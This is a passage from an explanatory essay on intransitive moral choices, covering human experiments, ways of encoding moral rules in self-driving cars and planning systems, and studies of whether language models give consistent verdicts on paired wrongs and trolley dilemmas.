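Each group is worse off than the one above it and would gain more in total from treatment. Someone who wants to do the most good, or who gives priority to the worst off, should therefore choose the lower group in every pair. But Voorhoeve and colleagues expected many people to use a similarity rule, which works like Tversky's threshold rule. People who use it ignore a respect in which two options look alike and choose the option that is better where they differ. Groups A and B look similar in how much each patient would gain but very different in size, so people who use this rule would choose A. They would also choose B over C. But A and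 C differ noticeably in both respects, and people who then help the worse-off patients will choose C over A.

The 79 participants in the analysis judged each pair three times, and Voorhoeve and colleagues took a participant to prefer whichever group she chose at least twice. By this measure, 58 per cent preferred A to B and 54 per cent preferred B to C, but 58 per cent preferred C to A, so a health service that put each pair to a majority vote could not rank the three groups consistently.

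Individual participants produced cycles too. Twenty-eight people (about 35 per cent) had a cycle of the kind the similarity rule predicts, while four (5 per cent) had a cycle of another kind. If both kinds had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would occur about once in 100,000 times. Mistakes could make one kind more common if people were mostly guessing on the close pairs, but many participants gave similarity as their reason. One chose A because "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem".

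Others suggested to Voorhoeve and colleagues that participants were trying to achieve the largest total gain and had miscalculated, since the totals, 2.40 and 2.43, are almost equal. But in pairs where the totals were easier to work out, the vast majority helped the worse-off group even when this reduced the total. The similarity rule best explained the choices of 42 per cent of participants. The layout of the questions may have encouraged them to use it, because the number of patients appeared in much larger type than the health scores.

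These cycles don't directly contradict the results for the 28 participants in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. Three answers per pair are too few to establish a person's probability of choosing each option. Someone who picks the wrong option 40 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of picking it at least twice in three attempts, so some participants with cycles may have satisfied the weak utility model. However, Voorhoeve and colleagues chose groups that were likely to produce cycles in one direction, and mistakes alone don't easily explain why so many cycles went that way.

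The war dilemma gave people less opportunity to use the similarity rule. Participants usually saw a whole range of outcomes at once, and each step along the range added at least a million deaths. A person could pass that test and still make circular choices between pairs of nearly equal groups. Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that philosophers should not test moral theories on cases where people are prone to ignore a small difference. This would rule out some of the examples Temkin has used to question transitivity.

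### People who can't decide

All of these experiments required an answer, so even someone with no ranking had to pick something. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, studied people who feel torn in dilemmas about harm as a means and harm as a side effect. They open with President Truman's choice between invading Japan, which would have killed many civilians as a side effect, and dropping atomic bombs on civilians, which was expected to cause fewer deaths in total. They studied felt conflict rather than transitivity, but they found evidence in favour of letting participants opt out of a dilemma.

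In the war dilemma, a participant might have chosen the halfway option because she couldn't decide between the civilians and the soldiers. If she did so every time, her choices would have looked perfectly consistent. An opt-out answer would help distinguish people who think a compromise is right from people who have no view.

### Consistent amounts and changing rules

People can judge 21 versions of the war dilemma in random order without contradicting themselves, even though judging a single trolley case can change their verdict on the next. The versions of the war dilemma differed only in their numbers. The civilians always died because of a bombing campaign, so nothing drew attention to a new moral rule. In a trolley sequence, the numbers usually stay the same while the way the victim dies changes. Someone who turns the trolley but refuses to push a person has not violated GARP, because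 her two choices don't concern the same kind of killing.

Across the three framings of the war dilemma, 78 per cent of participants changed at least some of their answers between their two rounds, and about half of these people had no violations in either round. The weight given to civilians' lives was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, 0.61 when neither group was willing, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. People therefore seem to form a new ranking when the story changes. In this case they had a good reason, since someone who volunteers for a war has accepted some of its risks. Most participants applied that reason consistently, with 69 per cent never allowing more deaths in a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing.

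An order effect could involve a similar change of weights without a good reason. Suppose a woman gives civilians a weight of 0.61, but would give them 0.80 if she had just read about a man pushed off a footbridge. She would pass the test if she used either weight for all 21 versions. Researchers would detect her inconsistency only if they compared her choices before and after the Footbridge case. To test for this, they could ask one group about the war first and another about the footbridge first, then compare the groups' weights and numbers of violations.

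## Writing moral rules into machines that make many decisions

A person can leave open how her moral rules combine until a hard case comes up, but a programmer has to decide this in advance, because a machine needs some procedure for choosing and will apply it every time. Engineers have proposed priority orders, numerical scores and votes among rules for doing this.

The three options that formed a cycle under the bystander's rules illustrate the drawbacks of each procedure. In option A, the trolley kills a 10-year-old on a side track. In option B, someone pushes two 80-year-olds into its path. In option C, nobody intervenes and three 50-year-olds die.

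### Priorities, scores and votes

| Procedure | Choice | Can it produce a cycle? | A common verdict it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-harm rule first | C | No | Turn the trolley from five people onto one |
| Numbers rule first | A | No | Do not push one person to save five |
| Youth rule first | B | No | Do not kill a hundred 80-year-olds to spare one child |
| Weighted score | A | No | Do not push one person to save five |
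| Majority of the rules | None | Yes | None, but it may give no answer |

A strict priority order gives every option a fixed place, so the rankings can't form a cycle and adding an option can't change how two others rank. However, the top rule then overrides the lower rules, no matter how much of what they protect would be lost.

A weighted score lets a programmer balance moral rules against each other. Suppose she adds 1 point for each death and another 0.5 if the victim is a child. She adds no further points for letting people die, 0.75 for diverting the trolley onto someone and 2 for pushing someone in front of it. The machine picks the option with the lowest total.

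| Option | Deaths | Child | How they die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Majorities of the rules ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. The score ranks A first, C second, and B third, so it matches the majority only in placing A above B. B loses to C partly because the score treats a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old alike, which the youth rule does not. If the programmer lowered the penalty for pushing to less than 1, B would beat C. If she raised the penalty for a child's death above 1.25, C would beat A. If she did both, B would beat A, and the score would no longer match the majority on that pair.

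The same weights also produce a surprising result when the machine can push one person to save five. Pushing adds 3 penalty points and letting the five die adds 5, so the machine pushes. A penalty above 4 for the push itself would prevent this, but with any finite penalty the machine would still push if enough people were on the track.

If the machine follows the majority of its rules, the cycle returns and the machine needs a way to break the deadlock. It could use the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each rule ranks it. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A, B and C all get 3. A fourth option, D, is to push four 79-year-olds. D is worse than B under all three rules, since more people die, they are younger, and the machine pushes more of them. First place now earns 3 points, second 2 and third 1, so A and C get 5 points each, D gets 2, and B wins with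 6. Adding D therefore makes the machine choose B and push two people, which is the attraction effect that psychologists have found in people.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebooks, or priority orders of rules, that the self-driving car developer nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. Each rule is a function that takes a complete course of events, including the paths of other road users, and returns a number for how badly those events violate the rule. A speed rule might count the time spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against injuring people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Because the rules measure degrees of violation, a car that has to break one can break it as little as possible.

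A rulebook can leave some rules unranked. One course of events, *x*, is at least as good as another, *y*, if every rule on which *x* does worse has a higher-ranking rule on which *x* does better. Censi and colleagues proved that this relation is transitive. Suppose *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, but *x* does worse than *z* on some rule. Then on that rule, *x* does worse than *y* or *y* does worse than *z*. Either way, by definition, whichever does worse in that pair does better on some higher-ranking rule. If *x* doesn't do better than *z* on that rule, the same reasoning leads to a still higher one. Because the rulebook has finitely many rules, repeating this must eventually lead to a rule on which *x* does better than *z*.

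If a rulebook leaves the numbers, youth and active-harm rules unranked, it also leaves A, B and C unranked, which avoids the cycle. Each option does worse than each of the others on some rule and does not make up for it by doing better on a higher-ranked one. Leaving the options unranked can be useful while people are still debating the priorities, but the car has to choose one. Developers therefore add priorities until the order is complete, or merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum.

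In one test, the planning software of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards it. At the permitted rate of braking, the car needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the software steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The priority on fault worked much like the active-harm rule, since it led the planner to select a faster collision over one that the car would have caused.

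Under a strict order of this kind, the lower rules will rarely matter, because impact energy can vary by tiny amounts and two paths will rarely tie on it. Telling the car to ignore differences below some threshold can produce a cycle, as it did when Tversky's employer compared IQ scores this way. Rounding each measurement to fixed steps before comparing the paths avoids the cycle, because each path then has a fixed score.

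In 2019, nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They ranked human safety first and considered the other priorities open to discussion. They thought public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should settle those that concern safety and liability.

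### Judging one step or a whole plan

A rulebook scores a whole trajectory, but other systems make each decision separately. An "ethical governor", for example, permits or blocks each act as it comes up. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls separate decision-making myopic, in contrast to considering the long-term effects of a series of actions. A governor that applied the active-harm rule would stop Mary from turning either of Huemer's two dials, even though turning both would leave both prisoners better off.

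Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), apply moral rules to a machine's entire policy, which specifies what it will do in every situation it could reach. The program looks for the policy π that solves

maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π).

Here V(π) is how well the policy performs the machine's task, and ρ(π) is a moral test that the policy either passes or fails. In one version of the test, modeled on divine command theory, a policy fails if it has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. Another version is based on the idea that people have several duties that can conflict. Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total over the whole policy must stay within a limit. These two tests resemble two responses to the problem of accumulated risk, a ban on all risk and a limit on the total. However, the second test discounts future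 penalties, so neglecting a duty late in a journey uses up less of the limit than neglecting it at the start.

If a death is a forbidden state, options A, B and C all fail the first test. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developer to reconsider the design. The second test can be too permissive. If the penalties are the totals from the weighted score and the limit is 3, A passes with 2.25 and C with exactly 3, so the machine may choose whichever suits its task. A delivery robot beside the track could then let three people die because pulling the switch would delay its delivery.

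Developers can calculate how much value a machine loses by following moral requirements. Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest difference in value, across all situations, between the best policy and the best moral policy. In driving simulations, their method found policies that met the moral requirements. In a user study, experts in planning and robotics made fewer errors and worked faster with the method than when they changed the machine's goals directly. These results concern how easily developers can implement a moral test and don't establish which test is right.

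Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that this method may find no moral policy at all. They also want a machine to consider several moral theories at once. Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will receive more in two hours. For each hour he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. He could take his neighbour Carla's insulin without permission, which would have these results:

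| Result of taking the insulin | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both live | 60% |
| Only Hal dies | 15% |
| Only Carla dies | 15% |
| Both die | 10% |

In the first hour, waiting leads to 0.6 deaths on average and stealing to 0.5, so a machine that looked only one hour ahead would calculate little difference between them. Over both hours, Hal's chance of surviving without the insulin is 0.4², or 16 per cent, so waiting throughout leads to 0.84 deaths on average. Waiting an hour before stealing leads to 0.8, and stealing at once still leads to 0.5. The case for stealing at once is therefore much stronger over two hours. A rule against theft would still forbid it, and stealing gives Carla a 25 per cent chance of dying.

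Kolker and colleagues combine such theories by imagining how each decision would look afterwards, a method they take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For every possible outcome of an action, the program compares the action with each alternative. There is a valid complaint against the decision if the outcome violates a moral theory that an outcome of the alternative does not, and the action was more likely than the alternative to violate that theory. The program chooses the course of action with the lowest probability of such a complaint.

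For example, a company could either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, people can complain that it passed up a chance to save lives. If it does the research and fails, they can't make that complaint, because the company took a reasonable risk. This approach works well when the problem is uncertain outcomes. With A, B and C, however, every outcome is certain and every option is worse than another under some rule. If the three rules rank equally, anything the machine does will give someone a complaint, and the options tie. The programmer can avoid this by ranking the theories, but she is then using a priority order again.

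### Votes among moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, used voting in programs that learn by trial and error. Each moral theory has a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the theories vote at every step. A theory's vote takes into account an act's future effects, including the likely results of later combined votes.

Adding up the theories' scores, weighted by credence, requires a common unit. If utilitarianism counts deaths and deontology counts violations of duty, someone has to decide how many deaths equal one violation. Ecoffet and Lehman tried two ways to avoid that decision in simple computer versions of trolley cases.

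The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes to cast over a series of decisions. With a single trolley case, the best strategy for both theories was to cast all their votes at once, so the one with the higher credence won whether two people or many were on the main track. The method also failed to compromise in a case where the machine could push a large man, divert the trolley onto two people or let it hit a larger group. Utilitarianism favoured pushing and deontology favoured doing nothing. Nash voting essentially never chose to divert the trolley, although that was a reasonable middle course.

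When the series contained two trolley cases and the number of people in the second was unknown, theories saved votes in low-stakes cases for later. This made the machine more sensitive to the stakes. But its verdict on the second case can also depend on how many votes each theory used on the first, so a vote budget can create an order effect.

In their second method, variance voting, the program rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same average spread. This method did choose the compromise when the two credences were similar. It can also rank A, B and C. Suppose the three rules have equal credence and score the options by the number of deaths, the average age of the dead, and the penalties of 0, 0.75 and 2 for how they die. After rescaling, the totals are 0.15 for A, 0.00 for C and −0.15 for B. The order is the same as with the weighted score, but the spread of the scores now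 determines how much each rule counts, instead of the programmer's judgment.

Because the spread depends on the available options, adding one can change the choice. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this with a "doomsday" option that neither theory would ever choose. With five people on the main track, the theories give these scores:

| Theory | Turn the trolley onto one | Let five die | Doomsday |
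|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the machine faces only this decision and gives utilitarianism a credence of 60 per cent. Without the doomsday option, the act each theory ranks higher leads by 2 points after rescaling. Weighted by credence, the leads are 1.2 for turning and 0.8 for doing nothing, so the machine turns the trolley. With the doomsday option, the utilitarian scores are spread so widely that rescaling shrinks a difference of four deaths to 0.03 points, while the deontological lead for doing nothing shrinks only to 0.22. The weighted leads are now 0.02 for turning and 0.09 for doing nothing, so the machine does nothing and five people die.

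Removing the doomsday option before the vote would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in more complicated cases. They trace the problem to Arrow's theorem. Variance voting never chooses an act that every theory ranks below another, so it can't also ignore irrelevant options unless one theory always determines the outcome. The doomsday option didn't affect Nash voting, but they suspect that, as a result, Nash voting sometimes chooses an act that every theory ranks below another.

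### When no ranking satisfies every principle

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings from several voters. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines face a deeper difficulty, because no ranking of outcomes may satisfy all our moral convictions even if we know exactly what they are. His examples come from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's work on which populations are better than others. One of them produces a cycle as follows:

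1. Begin with a population in which everyone has an excellent life.
2. Make these people slightly better off and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
3. Even out everyone's welfare at a level just above that of the people who were added. If there are enough of them, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
4. Improve everyone's life by a tiny amount, so that all the lives are still barely worth living. This is better.
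5. The final population is therefore better than the original one. But it also seems that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If we began with that one, we have a contradiction.

Eckersley expects similar cycles wherever a machine pursues several goals, such as welfare, freedom and fairness. Weighting the goals doesn't solve the problem, because any single ranking of outcomes must break one of the principles. Learning a single ranking from people doesn't help either, because people's choices between pairs of outcomes reflect the same conflict. He concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes.

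He proposes letting the machine leave some comparisons undecided. In a cycle, it must leave at least two undecided. If the machine ranks A above B and B above C with certainty, transitivity requires it to rank A above C, so it can't leave only that last comparison undecided.

The machine could instead assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Eckersley proves that with a cycle of *n* principles, at least one principle will still have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. For example, any ranking of A, B and C violates at least one of the verdicts that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The probabilities of violating each verdict therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. The bystander who follows one of her three rules at random reaches this minimum, since she goes against each verdict a third of the time.

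A machine that is uncertain still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. In a trolley case there is no time to ask, and doing nothing is option C, the same result as following the active-harm rule. Random choice would avoid systematically favouring one principle over another, but Kolker and colleagues exclude it from their system, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The three 50-year-olds could reasonably object to dying because of a random number, though they might object just as strongly to a fixed policy under which people in their position always die.

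### Learning the weights from a crowd

If engineers can't justify one set of weights, they could ask the public. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach with answers from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each of 13 dilemmas, the visitor chooses which of two groups should die. The groups can include children, elderly people, doctors, athletes and pets, as passengers or as pedestrians crossing legally or illegally. The data included 18 million choices by 1.3 million people.

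The system uses each person's choices to learn a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or elderly men who die. An outcome's score is the sum of its weighted features. If **β** is the list of weights, and **x** and **z** describe two outcomes, the person chooses **x** over **z** with probability Φ(**β** · (**x** − **z**)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choice is more predictable when the scores differ more. The system then averages everyone's weights and picks the outcome that scores highest under those averages.

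Because each outcome has one fixed score, the system can't produce a cycle, and removing a losing option never changes the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, under their model, a wide range of voting methods would accept the outcome with the highest average score. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the approach to a different standard, which ranks one outcome above another if a majority prefers it. For natural models of people's preferences, both standards select the same outcome.

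To check how much information averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices with a Borda count over the models of individual voters. The two methods agreed in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This shows that the average represents the individual models well, but those models rest on only about 14 choices per person. If a person's choices really formed a cycle, her model would treat at least one of them as a random error.

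The system also has no feature for whether the car stays on course or swerves, so it can't learn the active-harm rule, however people answer, and would evaluate A, B and C only by who dies. It doesn't keep a record of earlier choices either, so if the same people were in danger repeatedly, it would sacrifice the same ones every time.

### Public preferences and the law

In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the findings of the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that had recorded almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for letting the car stay on course was much weaker. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries and stronger in a group that included much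 of Latin America, differences that are lost in a worldwide average. The participants were also not a representative sample, because they had chosen to visit the website.

A year earlier, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had rejected the youth rule for automated driving. Its 2017 guidelines prohibit distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission held that no standard for decisions in genuine dilemmas could be beyond ethical question.

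Germany made part of this binding in 2021. Under its Road Traffic Act, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must put human life above other interests. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A European Union regulation of 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and also forbids the car to put the lives of its occupants above those of people outside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and does not rank potential victims.

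A car that used the crowd's weights for girls and elderly men would therefore break German law, however many people shared the preference. The ban on using personal characteristics also removes the cycle among A, B and C by eliminating one of the three rules. The numbers rule and the active-harm rule both rank A above B and differ only on whether C is better than the other two. The ban doesn't determine whether the car should kill one person or let three die.

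### Whether trolley cases mislead engineers

Many engineers think trolley cases are the wrong place to start. Eckersley writes that such questions seem somewhat absurd to the people who build these machines, whose main problems are recognising pedestrians and cyclists from unreliable sensor data and predicting what the car's controls will do. A car that could foresee a dilemma accurately enough to choose whom to hit could usually have avoided it by braking earlier. In trolley cases, every outcome is also certain, which is almost never true on a road.

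Censi and colleagues reply that a self-driving car has to solve a trolley problem in a split second. Their collision test shows why engineers must decide what the car should do in such cases, even if they are rare. When a crash is unavoidable, the planner will still do something, and its priorities determine what. Noothigattu and colleagues would have their system choose only after every technical means of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law had not settled the matter.

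A better reason to study these conflicts is that cars distribute risk on ordinary journeys. When a car overtakes a cyclist, moving further out protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose a setting that keeps the car nearer to the cyclist adds a one in ten million chance of killing her each time. No single pass looks like a trolley case, but over a hundred million passes the setting will kill about ten cyclists. A manufacturer that chooses it has traded those deaths against other risks or shorter journeys, even though no car was set to hit a particular person. Eckersley himself thinks the trade-off between saving time and reducing accidents is a more fruitful question than the trolley problem.

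He also names machines that routinely choose between people's interests. Some hospitals might use software to allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests, and courts use programs that estimate whether a defendant is dangerous. Autonomous weapons may have to weigh the lives of soldiers against those of civilians. The designer of a hospital system can't avoid conflicts between helping more patients and helping younger ones, because the system is meant to resolve them.

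## Whether language models give consistent verdicts

A rulebook or a weighted score gives a machine a ranking that anyone can read. Nobody writes such a ranking for a large language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that the text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and the ratings from many people who may apply different standards. A model can therefore answer a question about a trolley without using any ranking of moral rules. To find out whether it uses one, researchers have to examine its choices, as psychologists do with people.

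### Seven kinds of wrong, compared in pairs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a man stops his wife from leaving home. Seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs. The researchers used a different set of wrongs for each of six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all.

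Researchers can often read a language model's choice probabilities directly, so they don't need to repeat each question as they do with people. A model produces text in small units called tokens, and it calculates a probability for every possible token before selecting one. Wasson and colleagues told the models to answer only "1" or "2" and recorded the probabilities of those two tokens.

They then applied the three tests that Regenwetter and colleagues had used on people. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

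| Model | One ranking, followed at least half the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | A mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

No model passed any test in all 12 sets, but the choices were far from random. If a coin toss settled each pair, only 0.24 per cent of sets would fit a single ranking, whereas 60 per cent did. A set fails if even one of its 35 possible groups of three forms a cycle. GPT-5.2 failed the first test at only one severity level, with the same single cycle in both orders. That cycle involved a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product.

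The low figure for mixtures is also weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. If a model picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* with probability 0.99 each, a mixture of rankings requires it to pick *x* over *z* with probability at least 0.98. A model that picked *x* over *z* with probability 0.95 would fail, although a single ranking would describe its choices almost perfectly. Llama 4 had one set that passed the 90 per cent test but failed the mixture test.

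### Swapping the options and averaging the answers

Swapping the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At the fifth severity level, Gemini's ranking came out almost exactly backwards:

- **Original order:** physical care (worst), sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty.
- **Swapped order:** loyalty (worst), authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care.

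One would expect roughly this result from a model that chose mainly by position. Such a model can even pass a test of transitivity. If the seven kinds of wrong always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first one shown will rank them in that sequence. These reversals arose within a single question that included both wrongs, whereas the order effects in people came from a case they had judged earlier.

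When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models passed both the weaker single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad, as most people did in the study by Regenwetter and colleagues. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages but not on any single set.

There is a mathematical reason for this. An average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, so averaging can make choices fit that model but can never stop them from fitting it. With a single ranking, averaging can work in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two orderly sets of choices average to a cycle:

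| | *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *x* over *z* | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | None |

They call the orderly averages an artifact and write that the average rankings matched no individual set. That is true of three of the four models, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to the one they list for it at the fourth severity level, in both orders.

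Averaging over the two orders can also reveal a tendency that the effect of order obscures. Suppose a model picks cruelty to cats as worse than graffiti with probability 0.95 when the cruelty comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The average of 0.55 removes the effect of position and leaves a slight tendency to judge cruelty worse. But someone who asks the question only once gets an answer that depends mostly on which wrong she mentioned first.

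The experiment has several limits. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, because they could not read the probabilities after a model had deliberated. They left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide these probabilities. A model's first token may also differ from the answer it would give at greater length. At every level, people rated the violation of physical care as more severe than the violation of loyalty, so the average rankings may partly reflect the severity of the wrongs rather than a ranking of values. The researchers questioned the models between January and April 2026, and later models may behave differently.

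### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues took 50 characters from the Moral Machine, such as a male athlete and an old woman, and asked seven models which of each pair a runaway car should sacrifice. They used four wordings and presented the characters in both orders, and concluded that no single ranking with random noise could explain the answers.

Their standard is stricter than the ones above. If a model picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* at least half the time each, it must pick *x* over *z* at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. A model that picked *x* over *y* 90 per cent of the time, *y* over *z* 90 per cent and *x* over *z* 80 per cent would count as intransitive, though its choices contain no cycle. Some models did produce cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed the male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than the old woman,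 and the old woman rather than the athlete.

To explain such patterns, Chawla and colleagues also tried a mixture of rankings, but allowed some answers to be random. On their model, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is how often ranking *k* applies, αₖ is the share of its answers that are random, and θᵢₖ is the score it gives *i*. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. In most cases, this model predicted choices it had not been fitted to at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was among the largest for the Moral Machine dilemmas.

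The number of rankings needed to account for a model's verdicts was one for Google's Gemma 4 31B, about two for the older Gemma 3 12B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4's ranking protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. The main ranking in human answers to the same dilemmas, with a weight of 59 per cent, was similar to Gemma 4's. Another, with a weight of 26 per cent, favoured doctors and executives over children and pregnant women.

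This result is compatible with Wasson and colleagues' finding that most of their sets did not fit a mixture. They tested whether a mixture could reproduce the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for random answers and tested whether a mixture predicted better than one ranking.

It is less clear that the separate rankings are moral outlooks. The same method also found several rankings when models compared the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, which is 19th, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues think the multiple city rankings come from confusion about particular cities, while those on moral questions come from a plurality of values. But a model could be confused about moral questions too, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

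### Dilemmas that get harder step by step

None of these experiments tested whether a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps. From the second step on, the prompt included the story so far and the model's own previous choices. In a similar but shorter example, someone who badly needs money finds a wallet and must decide whether to return it. A stranger then claims the wallet but seems unfamiliar with it, and finally threatens the finder with a knife.

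Wu and colleagues conclude that models have "non-transitive" preferences. Their evidence is how often three of the models chose an option that served one value over an option that served another:

| Choice | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Sanctity over fairness | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| Care over fairness | 52% | 53% | 54% |

All three models chose care over fairness slightly more often than not, so their overall choices fit the ranking care, sanctity, fairness and don't form a cycle. The preference for care over fairness is weaker than Chawla and colleagues' strict standard requires, but that is a much smaller failing than a cycle. The percentages combine many different dilemmas, though, so they can't show whether a model's judgments about any particular three options formed a cycle.

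Other results in the same study suggest fairly stable priorities. On a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, every model's preference for care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 through all five steps. Wu and colleagues report that no model's preference for any value changed direction, although their figures show Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for sanctity falling from +0.02 to −0.083. Some comparisons between two values changed much more. Llama 3 70B chose authority over liberty 62 per cent of the time at the first step and 33 per cent at the last.

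Such a change might come from the model's earlier answers or from the harder dilemma. Presenting the same late step with and without the history can distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues did this and report that models without the history favoured care and made choices that had little consistency from step to step, which suggests that the earlier answers have some influence.

### Trolley cases and instructions

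Models agree on the Switch case. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all judged it permissible to turn the trolley and described their reasoning as utilitarian. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), Ding, Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models on 27 "Absurd Trolley Problems", a public collection with cases involving lobsters and the *Mona Lisa*. All 14 turned the trolley from five people onto one, and from five onto four.

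Ding and colleagues presented each case under ten conditions, one with no moral guidance and nine that each gave instructions to follow a different outlook. This produced 3,780 answers. The table shows four of the conditions.

| Instruction | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

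A model that changes its verdict when told to put family first is following an instruction, so the range from 31 to 82 per cent is not a sign of inconsistency. The models are inconsistent when their verdicts contradict their reasoning. Under the deontological instruction, for example, a model might explain that one must never harm the innocent and then pull the lever. Ding and colleagues also compare the models with public votes, but this comparison is unreliable because they put the share of people who would sacrifice themselves to save five at 38 per cent in one place and 82 per cent in another.

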